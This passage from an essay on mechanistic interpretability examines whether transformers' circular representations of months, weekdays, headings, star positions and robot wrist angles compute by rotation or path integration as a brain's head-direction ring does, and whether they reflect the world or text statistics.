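The circular structure is missing while the model does the adding. Feucht and colleagues found the month and weekday circles in layer after layer at the token naming the starting month or day. But at the last token, where the adding happens, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer became available. Engels and colleagues had likewise found a circle for the answer late in Mistral, at layer 25, after subtracting the parts of the activation explained by the starting day and the number of days.

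### Turning on circles of ten

The layer that does the adding does contain circles, but they are based on the decimal system. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sum by its position on several circles at once, including ones on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5 and 10. The sum 14 is at 144° on the circle of ten, the same position as 4 and 24, and at the position for even numbers on the circle of two.

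On a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart and easy to confuse, while on a circle that repeats every two, they are on opposite sides. When the researchers switched off the two neurons that handle odd and even numbers, the model became more likely to be off by one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark had already found this kind of code for plain addition in three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They describe it as a helix because the numbers also lie along a straight line. They propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm, which rotates one number's position by the other's angle. On the circle of ten, August is at 288° and six is at 216°. The angles add up to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the position of 14.

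The main evidence that transformers calculate by moving around the circle is that the sum's helix appears at the last token and affects the answer. This shows the result of the calculation, but several methods could produce it. The neurons in layer 18 resemble entries in a table as much as parts of a turning dial. For questions about hours, one neuron multiplies a signal that is on when the starting hour is a multiple of five by a signal that is on when the number added is, for example, one, six or eleven. Each neuron writes a small arrow into the circle of five, and the arrows from several neurons add up to one that points at the right answer. The net effect is the same as a rotation, but it may be misleading to say that the model rotates anything.

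The weekday results are messier than those for months. The researchers' patches worked best when they numbered Monday as 5, which makes Friday 9 and three days after Friday 12, or Monday again. In a different experiment, their interventions worked best with Saturday as 0. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although they are confident that it uses the same neurons. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

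The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B calculates by rotating the month circle is poor. The circle still serves as an input and output code, since it holds the month in the question and later the month the model will answer. But the calculation in between needs only twelve distinguishable states that the model can convert to numbers, so it would still work if someone shuffled the months around the circle and adjusted the conversions to match. Smooth steering from one weekday to the next at layer 28 isn't good evidence for rotation either, because it moves an answer the model has already worked out.

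This weakens the claim that these models use the order of the month circle to do calendar arithmetic, which would have been the most direct way to satisfy the first view. The claim that a state is about August is less affected, since a distinct state for each month could carry that content even without a useful order. On the first view, the case for content is stronger for the decimal circles, whose arrangement matters to the sum, but their content is numerical.

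### Counting along a line

A calendar question involves a single step, while path integration adds up many. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closer match to path integration because the model must add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break. The evidence for the first view included how the model uses this count, but the question here is how the model computes it.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, which they liken to place cells, that each respond to a range of positions in the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider further along the line, as they do when brains represent larger numbers. The model also has features for the number of characters left, which the researchers compare to boundary cells, neurons that fire at a particular distance from a wall.

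The model counts the characters in a line by a method unlike anything in a ring attractor. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its inputs, so it cannot directly add up token lengths. Instead, the heads use the last line break as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so the amount of attention still on the line break gives a rough count.

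Suppose a head attends only to the line break for the first four tokens of a line and can look back over eight more. Early in the line, it will output an estimate of about 16 characters. Once the line break is out of reach, it will output an estimate of about 48, with a correction if the recent tokens were unusually long or short. One such head gives only a crude estimate, but other heads have different ranges, and the model adds their outputs together. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

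The line break acts like a landmark because it marks where the model's count begins. Programmers' tools use the symbols "@@" to mark where a changed passage of code begins. When the researchers inserted these symbols into ordinary prose, heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to the symbols as well, and the model became much less likely to break the line in the right place. Moving the white card misled the rat in a similar way.

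Each head that compares the count with the line width performs a real rotation, using a single linear map to slide the whole curve of counts along itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most tightly curved loops can't be shifted this way. However, each head's weights fix the size of the shift, whereas in the brain's ring it depends on the turning signal. The model also uses the shifted curve only for the comparison and doesn't store it as the next count.

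### All at once or one step at a time

A ring attractor and an attention head can both arrive at the sum of a series of turns $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_t$, but they take different routes:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \Delta_t \qquad\qquad \theta_t = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\Delta_i$$

The ring follows the left equation, and the attention head follows the right one, which needs the whole list of turns. Suppose an animal turns 30° left, 90° right and 45° left. The ring's bump goes to 30°, then −60°, then −15°. A transformer that reads the turns as text could add all three at the last token and get −15° without representing −60° anywhere.

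An error in the position of the ring's bump carries over into later headings, but a transformer that gets the sum wrong at one token can still get it right at the next, because it recomputes the sum from the list. The transformer needs the list to do this, however, whereas the ring can keep running for as long as the animal lives.

Adding everything at once works for turns on flat ground because their order doesn't matter. The order of other operations often does matter. If you swap the first two letters of ABC and then the last two, you get BCA, but if you do it the other way round you get CAB. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't keep track of arbitrary reorderings of five items over inputs of unlimited length. Trained models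 tend to learn shortcuts that work at the lengths they saw in training and fail beyond them. Adding turns around a circle is easier, because there are shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers. A transformer therefore has little need of a running state to keep track of heading.

Transformers can still track reorderings well by combining moves in groups. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a series of swaps and found that they learned one of two mechanisms. Both use an associative scan, which combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then combines those pairs in pairs, and so on. Eight moves take three rounds and a thousand take about ten. Each intermediate result is the combined effect of several consecutive moves, such as moves five to eight, and most of these results do not match any arrangement the items were in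 along the way.

Recurrent networks do better than transformers on long sequences. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the same kind of problem into lines of code that sometimes print the current state. Some linear recurrent networks did very well on it, while transformers still failed.

Transformers that write text before answering can avoid the limit, because the text feeds back as input and can hold the running state, as when a model notes its heading after every turn. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* reports that, in theory, enough written steps allow a transformer to follow reorderings that it otherwise can't. In practice, when ten models had to work out the final arrangement from documents describing a thousand room swaps, three solved all five documents, but five solved at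 most one. A written heading is also more like the ring's bump than the parallel sum is, because a mistake in it carries over to the next line unless the model goes back and checks.

### A taxi that remembers where it was

Transformers don't always start again from the list of moves. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network that other researchers had trained on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. The network reads a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" and "NW", and predicts the next move. Its training included no map, but the taxi's current intersection can be read from its activations almost perfectly.

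To find out how the network computes this, they erased parts of what it had stored at earlier tokens. On rides of about thirty moves, they could identify the current intersection 99.8 per cent of the time with nothing erased. Accuracy was still 99.0 per cent when they erased the stored past moves, but it fell to 14.8 per cent when they erased the stored past positions. When they kept only the latest past position, accuracy was 60 per cent, and with the last six it was 91.7 per cent. The network evidently computes its current position from its recent positions and the move it has just made.

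This is a running state, and so is closer to path integration than anything in the weekday results. Unlike the ring, which has only its present bump, the network uses several past positions, so it usually recovers when the wrong intersection briefly becomes the most active. Another difference is that a token can draw on earlier tokens only through lower layers, so a position can't go through more successive updates than the network has layers (48 here) unless the network writes the position out as text.

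Training seems to affect which method a network learns. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares transformers trained to navigate in different ways. The researchers erased the directions each network had read to test which layers still depended on them. A network trained on foraging no longer depended on the directions after about layer 8, because it had combined them into a position. Networks trained to produce short paths depended on them through all twelve layers, which the researchers interpret as continuing path integration.

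The taxi network has a circular feature for direction, a "goal compass" that gives the bearing from the current intersection to the destination, typically to within about 18°. When the researchers set the compass to a new direction at each move, the taxi moved in roughly that direction. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves, but the share of distant destinations it reached fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing a random plane of the same size made almost no difference.

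This is much better evidence of use than we have for the weekday circle. The compass steers the taxi, whereas the model converts the weekday circle to numbers before it calculates, so the compass is a better candidate for exploitation in the first view's sense. Beckmann and colleagues apply Shea and Williams's conditions to the network's map and conclude that it meets them. But the experiments set or removed the compass, so they don't show whether the network turns it from one move to the next or works out a new bearing each time from the taxi's position.

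### Building rotation in

Some researchers have deliberately built path integration into transformers. An ordinary transformer marks each token with a code for its position in the text. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, made this code recurrent, so the network updates it at each step. When the codes follow an animal's movements, two visits to the same spot can get similar codes, and attention can retrieve what was there before. The resulting networks developed units that respond like place cells and grid cells. Whittington and colleagues also showed that the design is closely related to existing models of the hippocampus.

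This is good evidence that attention is compatible with brain-like spatial codes. It isn't evidence that language models have them, because the part that does the path integration is recurrent and the researchers put it there. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, note that the design is also slow, since each code has to wait for the previous one. Their own networks turn the position code by an angle that depends on the token, and use the fact that successive turns on a circle combine into a single turn by their total:

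$$R(\theta_t)\cdots R(\theta_2)\,R(\theta_1) = R(\theta_1+\theta_2+\dots+\theta_t)$$

Here $R(\theta)$ is a rotation through the angle $\theta$. The network can add up all the angles at once and rotate only once, so it has a real path-integrating circle without a step-by-step loop. It also learns which tokens are movements and which are things seen along the way. When the order of the moves matters, the network can't add the angles this way and has to update one step at a time.

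Rambaud and colleagues point out that if the angles are fixed instead of learned, one of their designs becomes exactly the rotary position code used in many language models, including Llama and Mistral. In these models, each token advances the rotation by the same amount regardless of its content, so in this respect they are more like the plant's clock than the rat's compass.

### What would show rotation

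Several tests could distinguish a model that turns a circle from one that calculates in another way. If a model turns a circle, questions with the same answer should leave it in the same state, so patching the result of "six months after August" or "one month after January" into another task should have the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B's states for sums of 3 and 15 already fail this test. Questions that cross the end of the cycle should also be no harder than others. Finally, if researchers shifted the starting angle slightly, the answer should shift by the same angle. Weekdays are a poor choice for this last test because of their plateaus, but hues or compass bearings would work.

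Researchers could test for path integration by giving the model a written list of turns and changing only its internal state for the current heading, say by 40° after the fifth turn. If all the later headings were also off by 40°, the model would be carrying a running state, as the brain's ring does. If the later headings were correct, it would be adding up the list again each time.

The most convincing evidence would be the mechanism that updates the angle. In the fly, researchers have found the cells that move the bump around the ring. The equivalent in a transformer would be a set of heads or neurons that takes the current angle and the latest turn and produces the new angle, with a given turn shifting the angle by the same amount from any starting point on the circle.

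## Whether the circle corresponds to the world or to patterns in text

A rat's head-direction ring stays aligned with the room because the rat moves, sees where it has ended up and corrects the ring. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes this as internal dynamics gradually aligning with the world through action, and contrasts it with how developers train generative AI. A model trained only on text has no other access to days and seasons, so the match between its circles and the calendar must come from that text. The text might connect the circle to the calendar, much as the inner ear connects the ring to the head, or the circle might correspond only to patterns in the text.

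### How counting words produces a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that a circle of months can arise just from how often pairs of months appear near each other. They proved this for word embedding models, which are older and simpler than transformers and give each word one fixed vector. These models learn only from pairs of words. For words $i$ and $j$, what matters is the score

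$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words appear close together in a text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities that each word appears at all. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and about 0.18 if they appear together 20 per cent more often.

The scores for all pairs of words form a matrix. To a good approximation, training a word embedding model finds the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the matrix, is scaled by a constant called its eigenvalue. A word's vector consists of that word's entries in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

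For the months alone, the matrix has twelve rows and twelve columns. Karkada and colleagues assume that the score for two months depends only on the gap between them, so January and March have the same score as June and August, or December and February. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and write $C(d)$ for the score at a gap of $d$ months. Gaps of $d$ and $-d$ have the same score, since it makes no difference which month comes first. Now multiply the matrix by the list of numbers $\cos(30^\circ j)$, one for each month $j$. The result for month $i$ is

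$$\sum_j C(j-i)\cos(30^\circ j) = \sum_d C(d)\cos(30^\circ i + 30^\circ d) = \Big[\sum_d C(d)\cos(30^\circ d)\Big]\cos(30^\circ i)$$

The last step splits the cosine of a sum into a product of cosines minus a product of sines. The sine terms then cancel, because the gaps $d$ and $-d$ have equal scores and opposite sines.

Multiplying by the matrix has therefore given back the same list, times the constant in square brackets. Call that constant $\lambda_1$. The list of sines works in the same way and has the same eigenvalue. The squares of the twelve cosines add up to 6, so after scaling, month $i$ has the coordinates

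$$\sqrt{\lambda_1/6}\;\big(\cos 30^\circ i,\ \sin 30^\circ i\big)$$

The twelve months are points on a circle, 30° apart and in calendar order. The model could have learned this arrangement without a calendar, from text in which the gap between two months determines how often they appear together.

The same argument works for waves that repeat two, three or more times a year, so the months lie on several circles at once. The scores determine which circle is largest. If a month's score with itself is 1 and the score halves with each month of separation (summing the scores for both directions round the year), the eigenvalues for one, two and three waves a year are 1.95, 1 and 0.6. The yearly circle is then about 1.4 times as wide as the next one. If all pairs of different months had the same score, these eigenvalues would be equal and the months would show no order.

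A two-dimensional plot shows the largest circle, and a third dimension adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year. This wave explains why the month loop that Modell and colleagues found weaves up and down. They had also shown that if the similarity of two nearby vectors depends only on how close their values are, distance along the loop is proportional to distance in the concept. Karkada and colleagues explain where that similarity comes from.

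To test the theory, they counted word pairs in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. The scores for months depended closely on the gap between them and fell off roughly as in the example above, and their vectors formed the predicted loop. The vectors for all 365 dates also formed a loop when they treated each date as a single word. The vectors for the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that doesn't wrap around.

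They then looked at Google's transformer Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed the same kind of loop in its residual stream, and the years formed an open curve. This is good evidence that the explanation carries over to transformers, but the proof covers only models that give each word a fixed vector, whereas a transformer's vectors change with the context.

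### Stars on a sphere

The night sky is a more demanding test, because it has two dimensions and few people write about it systematically. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, examined seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They chose 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 others such as the Orion Nebula. They put each object into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activations at the last token.

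The researchers fitted a linear map from the eight directions in which the activations varied most to positions on a sphere. They left out one object each time and used the map to predict its position. At their best layers, all seven models except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had $R^2$ scores of 65 to 85 per cent, which is the share of the variation in position that the map accounted for. Their median errors were as low as 12° to 21°. A random guess would typically be 90° off, and a constellation typically has a radius of 10° to 15°.

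Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether the models were using a flat star chart instead. One coordinate on such a chart jumps from 360° back to 0° at the edge, and they found no trace of that coordinate in the directions they examined. The arrangement matches the sky as seen from the ground, with no consistent sign that the models also arranged the stars by distance from Earth.

It is unclear what the models use this sphere for. When the researchers asked directly for coordinates, the models that could reason first placed most stars and other objects within 1° of the right position. These included gpt-oss, which hardly has the sphere, so the models' precise knowledge of the sky must come from somewhere else. With more general sentences, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the sphere almost disappeared from the eight main directions. Nobody has yet changed a star's position on the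 sphere to see whether the model's answers change, so the evidence that the models use it is weaker than for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers asked whether word statistics could explain their finding. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) answered in October, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, that they can. They generalised the result about months to any symmetry, meaning any set of moves that leaves the word-pair scores unchanged. Examples are moving every month forward by the same amount and rotating the whole sky.

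For a sphere, the counterparts of sines and cosines are wave patterns called spherical harmonics. The three simplest give an object's position on the sphere, and the next five vary faster. The theory predicts both kinds, and Storan and colleagues found them in that order in five of the seven models. They conclude that the models don't contain a plain sphere, much as the month loop isn't a plain circle. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the angular separation between two objects accounted for about half of the variation in how similar their activations were.

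To find the source, the researchers examined 24 astronomy books and selected four stargazing guides, totaling 131,000 words, in which objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text. Vectors computed from word pairs in the guides also roughly recovered the objects' positions on the sphere. Their average agreement with the true positions was 0.55, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the language model and 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. In a simulation, guides 32 to 64 times as long would have matched the model.

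This is somewhat circular, since the researchers picked guides whose word counts already matched the layout of the sky. But the comparison with general text is informative. In a sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long as the guides, how often objects appeared together had practically no relation to how close they are in the sky, because many of the names have other uses. If the statistical explanation is right, the model's sphere comes mainly from a small part of its training text, which describes where to look in the sky.

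### A side effect or a trace of the seasons

Williams warns that a match between a model and the world may be a side effect. His example is a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that three language models' vectors for colour words partly mirrored how similar the colours look to people. A model might rely only on how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy". If that usage mirrors the colours, the vectors will too, even if their match with the colours plays no part in the model's success.

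The derivation for months seems to support this reading, since it produces a circle from word counts without using any facts about the Earth's orbit. Storan and colleagues' results for music support it more clearly. In Bach's chorales, shifting all the chords by the same interval, or turning major chords into their minor mirror images, hardly changes which chords occur together. The theory therefore predicts two interleaved circles of major and minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The researchers found these circles in vectors computed from the chorales and in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. The circles reflect how composers combine chords, so a circle need not correspond to anything beyond the sequences a model learned from.

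The best evidence for the other reading comes from a test by Karkada and colleagues. They changed the counts so that each pair of months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts, which made all the scores between months zero, though they summarise the test as removing every sentence in which two months appear together. In vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still lay on a circle in the right order, even though the argument above starts from those scores.

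Other words had preserved the order of the months. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten such seasonal words, together with the twelve months, were enough to recover the circle. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not recover it, because they are not tied to a season.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year $t$. Each seasonal word has a time $t_i$ at which it is most common, and its probability at other times is

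$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t-t_i)\big]$$

where $g$ is highest at the word's own season and averages zero over the year. Averaging over the year gives a probability for two words that depends only on how far apart their seasons are:

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big[1 + K(t_i-t_j)\big]$$

For example, suppose that "ski" and "snow" are both 50 per cent more common than average in mid-January and 50 per cent less common in mid-July, with a smooth wave in between. Then they appear together 12.5 per cent more often than chance predicts. If "beach" has the opposite pattern, it appears with "ski" 12.5 per cent less often than chance predicts. The symmetry that the derivation had to assume now follows from the seasons. The eigenvalues for the yearly wave grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 scores among the months makes little difference.

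This shows that the match between the circle and the year is not a coincidence. Snow falls in winter, people ski on it, and writers mention both along with the winter months. But it doesn't refute the side-effect reading, because the experiment removed only one source of textual evidence and left thousands of others, so the circle that survived the deletion still came entirely from word counts. The experiment shows that the circle reflects a broad pattern in the text, but not that a model succeeds because its circle matches the seasons.

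The time of year in this model is also the time of year a passage is about, based on the seasons where its writers live. In Australia, December is summer and people ski in August. But in English Wikipedia, "ski" appears with the northern winter, so the vectors reflect the seasons of the people who wrote most of the text.

On the other hand, a state isn't about text just because it depends on text. A rat's ring responds to electrical signals from the eyes and inner ear, but researchers don't conclude that it represents those signals. If a model has only learned to predict text, the functional account, discussed under the third view, is compatible with its circle representing either the world or patterns in text.

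Cases in which patterns in text differ from facts about the world would be more informative. One is the word "may", which is usually a verb. The verb use pulls the month away from its place on the circle in the Wikipedia vectors. Gemma also misplaces the month when given the word alone, but after "The month of the year is", the distortion fades as the activation passes through the layers. The state thus follows the month that the sentence is about, not the word's overall statistics. This counts against the narrowest textual interpretation, that the circle is only about word forms.

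The evidence from historical years, however, favors correspondence to patterns in text. Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curve of years around the two world wars, which they attribute to the many Wikipedia articles about those events. Years pass at the same rate in wartime, so the vectors there followed what people wrote about rather than the calendar. But the kinks were in the word embeddings, and a language model that reads dates in context might smooth them out, as Gemma did with "May".

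Transformers also learn from more than counts of word pairs. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on speech addressed to children, with separate tokens for spoken words and for things in the surroundings. The researchers measured how much a thing's presence helped the model predict the matching word. Early in training, this benefit was closely related to how often the two tokens had appeared together, but later improvements were not. The surroundings were themselves tokens, so the finding doesn't establish contact with the world.

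### Strengthening one match at a time

Williams proposes a direct test of the two readings. Researchers would alter the arrangement of a model's activations to match the facts more closely, and separately to match the statistics of the text more closely, then compare how much each change helped the model. Weakening either match should hurt the model, and weakening the one it relies on should hurt it more.

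The test works only where the facts differ from the statistics of the text. Williams suggests that "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". In a layer that relates countries to cities, one intervention could strengthen the pairing of Australia with Canberra, and another could strengthen its pairing with Sydney.

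Williams would score a model trained only to predict text by how well it predicts the next token across many contexts, including those where people write something false. For a model also trained on human feedback, Williams would score the accuracy of its answers. The results could differ, so researchers might conclude that the first model exploits the circle's match with the text and the second its match with the facts.

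Nobody appears to have published such a test. Chen and colleagues' experiment on city locations, discussed under the first view, comes closest, but it varied only the match with real geography. The deletion test changed the statistics, but it measured whether the circle survived, not whether any model got better or worse at a task.

Months would be a poor choice for Williams's test, because the gaps between them are almost the same in the calendar and in the text. The years around the world wars would be better, if a language model had the same kinks. Researchers could space the years evenly in one version and exaggerate the kinks in the other, then ask the model how much time had passed between two events. The night sky would also work, since angular separation accounts for only about half of the variation in Mistral's activations. An experimenter could move the stars' representations towards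 their true positions, or towards positions inferred from word counts in stargazing guides, and see which change gave better answers about neighbouring stars.

### Models with cameras and bodies

Many newer models learn from images as well as text, and some control robots. If lack of contact with the world limits the circles in models trained only on text, the circles in these newer models should have a stronger claim to represent the world. However, many of their heading codes were designed by engineers rather than learned.

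Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, compared language models with vision-language models, which have also learned from images. The models received only text describing two to five turns and the object visible after each, and had to name the object in view at the end. People got every question right. Qwen3-8B, a language model, got 41 per cent right when it had to answer immediately, and its vision-language counterpart got 59 per cent.

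The researchers conclude that visual training helps even when a model is given no images, but their results are mixed. Qwen2.5-32B scored 73 per cent and its visual counterpart only 60. When the models could reason in writing first, the visual version of Qwen3-32B scored 97 per cent and the text-only version 58.

Yang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations. In most layers, the probes identified the direction and angle of each turn more than 99 per cent of the time, but the resulting heading was much harder to decode. In a 28-layer visual model, the heading became easier to decode up to about layer 20, then harder as the model computed its answer. These models therefore represent individual turns much better than their running total, which is the quantity a head-direction ring represents.

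In navigation systems, engineers often supply the circle themselves. A transformer described in *Recursive Visual Imagination and Adaptive Linguistic Grounding for Vision Language Navigation* (2025) receives its heading as a sine and a cosine, along with its position. *RingNav* (2026) goes further and keeps a running heading. It stores the heading as a point on a circle, estimates each turn from camera images, and rotates the point:

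$$s_{t+1} = \frac{R(\widehat{\Delta\psi}_t)\,s_t}{\lVert R(\widehat{\Delta\psi}_t)\,s_t\rVert}$$

Here $s_t$ is the point on the circle, $\widehat{\Delta\psi}_t$ is the estimated turn and $R$ is a rotation by that angle. Dividing by the length keeps rounding errors from pushing the point off the circle. It doesn't correct errors along the circle, so if the system underestimated each of ten turns by 2°, the heading would end up 20° off. A rat's bump drifts in the dark for the same reason. The ring has path integration and a sensory signal about turns, but its designers decided in advance that the two stored numbers would stand for heading, and the rule that rotates them has no learned parameters.

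*PoseVLN* (2026) trains a navigation model to estimate its own pose, meaning its position and orientation, and to use that estimate as an input at the next step. Learning to estimate pose improved navigation, and feeding the estimates back improved it further. The learned estimates also worked better than poses calculated by adding up the movements the model had commanded, a method that ignores how far it actually moved. A running estimate that guides the next movement is much closer to what the brain's ring does than a weekday circle is, although here too the researchers trained the model specifically to produce it.

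Spatial codes can also emerge without anyone specifying their form. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that an agent trained to predict its own motion and what it would see developed units that fired at locations forming a regular grid, as grid cells do. Removing this code made the agent's path estimates less accurate. But the agent's network was recurrent, so this isn't evidence about transformers.

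The most informative case is a robot arm. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, which has one component that processes camera images and instructions and another that reads the arm's joint sensors and plans its movements. Orientation is circular, but the arm's wrist can turn only from −172.8° to 172.8°. When the researchers swept it through this range in simulation, the activations in the movement component traced an open arc rather than a circle. The ends of the arc were far apart, although the wrist poses they correspond to differ by only about 14°.

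This makes sense if the state is about the joint rather than how the hand looks. A wrist at one limit can't move the remaining 14° to the other and has to turn all the way back. When the researchers overrode the limit and turned the wrist through a full circle, the component that processes images returned to its starting state, since the images were the same, but the movement component didn't. The shape of each state thus depends on the sensor readings and, in the movement component, probably also on what the arm can do.

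The researchers then changed the wrist angle in the model's activations without moving the wrist. The model planned a turn in the opposite direction, about a third the size of the change (about 13° for a change of 40°). When they kept the change in place at every step, the wrist turned in the opposite direction by 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the change. The robot behaved as though its wrist was at the wrong angle and needed correcting. If the state had been a command, the wrist would have turned in the direction of the change.

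Green and colleagues found the same thing when they displaced the bump in a fly keeping a steady course, and the fly turned to bring it back. In both cases the state guides behaviour, and a false value produces an error that makes sense only if the state is about the current angle. The model result is far better evidence for content about the present state of the world than any experiment on weekday circles has provided. That model has sensors and controls movement, but it has no ring attractor and no evolved function.

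The researchers repeated the shape analysis, but not the interventions, on recordings from real robots, using MolmoBot and two other models. They could read the wrist's angle from the activations of all three, with $R^2$ between 0.52 and 0.69, but agreement among the models was lower for this angle than for hand position or gripper state.

MolmoBot still lacks the memory of a head-direction ring. It doesn't receive its previous actions, so it has to work out the situation again from its sensors each time it plans a few movements. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching for an object, the state for the current stage of the task often shifted from "reach" to "grasp", and the share of planned steps that closed the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. They suspect that the model treats a motionless arm as a sign to grasp because in its training demonstrations the arm stopped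 moving when the gripper closed.
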